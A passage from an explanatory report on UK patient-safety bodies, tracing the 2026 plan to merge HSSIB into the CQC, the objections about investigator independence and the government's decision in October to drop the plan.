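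The last limitation is that organisations can ignore a good report. Hunt cites the government-commissioned Dash review, which counted 1,400 recommendations in 30 reports over 30 years, and argues that too many lead to no change. He wants the law to require the National Quality Board, which brings together the leaders of national health bodies, to assess recommendations from inquiries, select committees and coroners, and to implement within six months any it agrees with. His list does not include HSSIB, although the same rule could easily cover its recommendations.

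### The plan to merge HSSIB with the inspector

For more than a year the government intended to abolish HSSIB and give its work to the CQC. The physician Penny Dash had recommended the transfer in her review of patient safety, published in July 2025. Ministers put it in the Health Bill in May 2026 but dropped the plan in October.

The Dash review found considerable duplication among the patient safety bodies, and many recommendations that led to no tangible improvement. In the May fact sheet, the Department of Health and Social Care argued that merging HSSIB into the CQC would make it clearer who does what. It also argued that hospitals would pay more attention to recommendations from their own regulator, and that the CQC would learn from HSSIB's methods. HSSIB's investigators would keep their powers and work in a separate unit. Other CQC staff could not see protected evidence unless a legal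 exception applied. The transfer would wait until the CQC, which was recovering from poor performance, was ready.

The argument about attention is reasonable for problems that hospitals can fix. It is weaker for AI, because the organisations that most need to act may be software companies and the MHRA, and the CQC regulates neither.

Opponents mostly objected that investigators inside a regulator could not be independent. Hunt asked in July 2025 what would happen if the regulator was at fault. He was hardly neutral, having set up many of the bodies under review, but his question was practical. In its prescribing investigation, HSSIB had called for better oversight by the CQC. After a merger, investigators would have had to address that recommendation to their own employer.

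Witnesses might also have become more cautious. In a Commons debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*, an MP said that the CQC has a legal duty to act on information it receives, so staff might worry that it would no longer protect what they told investigators. Even if the law kept investigation and regulation separate, as the department could argue, a doctor deciding whether to admit that he had stopped reading his letters might not study the exceptions in the Act. He would see that the investigators worked for an organisation that could prosecute his hospital.

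The CQC also had doubts, warning that it might have to argue against itself in the High Court, according to HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court*. This could presumably happen if its prosecutors asked the court for evidence that its investigators wanted to protect. The CQC stood to gain the new powers, so its objection deserves more weight than one from the organisation that stood to lose them.

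HSSIB itself did not call for ministers to abandon the transfer. On the day of the King's Speech, which announces the government's legislation, HSSIB (2026) said its focus was on keeping investigation separate from the CQC's regulatory work. It still faced abolition when it welcomed the Commission's report in September, which may be another reason its response was polite.

Unlike the opponents, Patient Safety Learning did not reject the move to the CQC. In its July 2025 response to the DHSC review, it agreed that patient safety roles needed simplifying and welcomed the decision to keep HSSIB's expert investigators. But it asked how the government would protect the investigators' independence, which it considered important to their credibility and to the trust of patients and staff. It also wanted HSSIB's training for NHS staff to continue with at least the same resources.

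The charity was much firmer about another of Dash's proposals, to have the MHRA host the Patient Safety Commissioner. It had "significant reservations" because the commissioner might need to criticise the MHRA's regulation of medicines and devices. Investigators might likewise need to criticise the CQC, so the charity's different treatment of the two proposals is a little surprising. It may have thought a separate unit would be enough protection.

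Members of the Patient Safety Management Network, which the charity hosts, were more sceptical when they discussed the transfer on 29 May 2026. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports that they feared conflicts of interest, thought staff might speak less openly, and doubted that the legal protections would last. The members manage safety in the NHS, so they have some knowledge of what makes staff willing to speak, but their views were gathered in a discussion rather than a survey.

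On 22 October the Department of Health and Social Care updated its fact sheet to say that the bill would preserve HSSIB's current status. The bill was still in the House of Lords in mid-November, according to UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026). HSSIB remains a separate public body under the Health and Care Act 2022 and will keep its powers unless Parliament decides otherwise. It should therefore still be independent of the CQC, and free to criticise it, when it reports on ambient voice technology in summer 2027.
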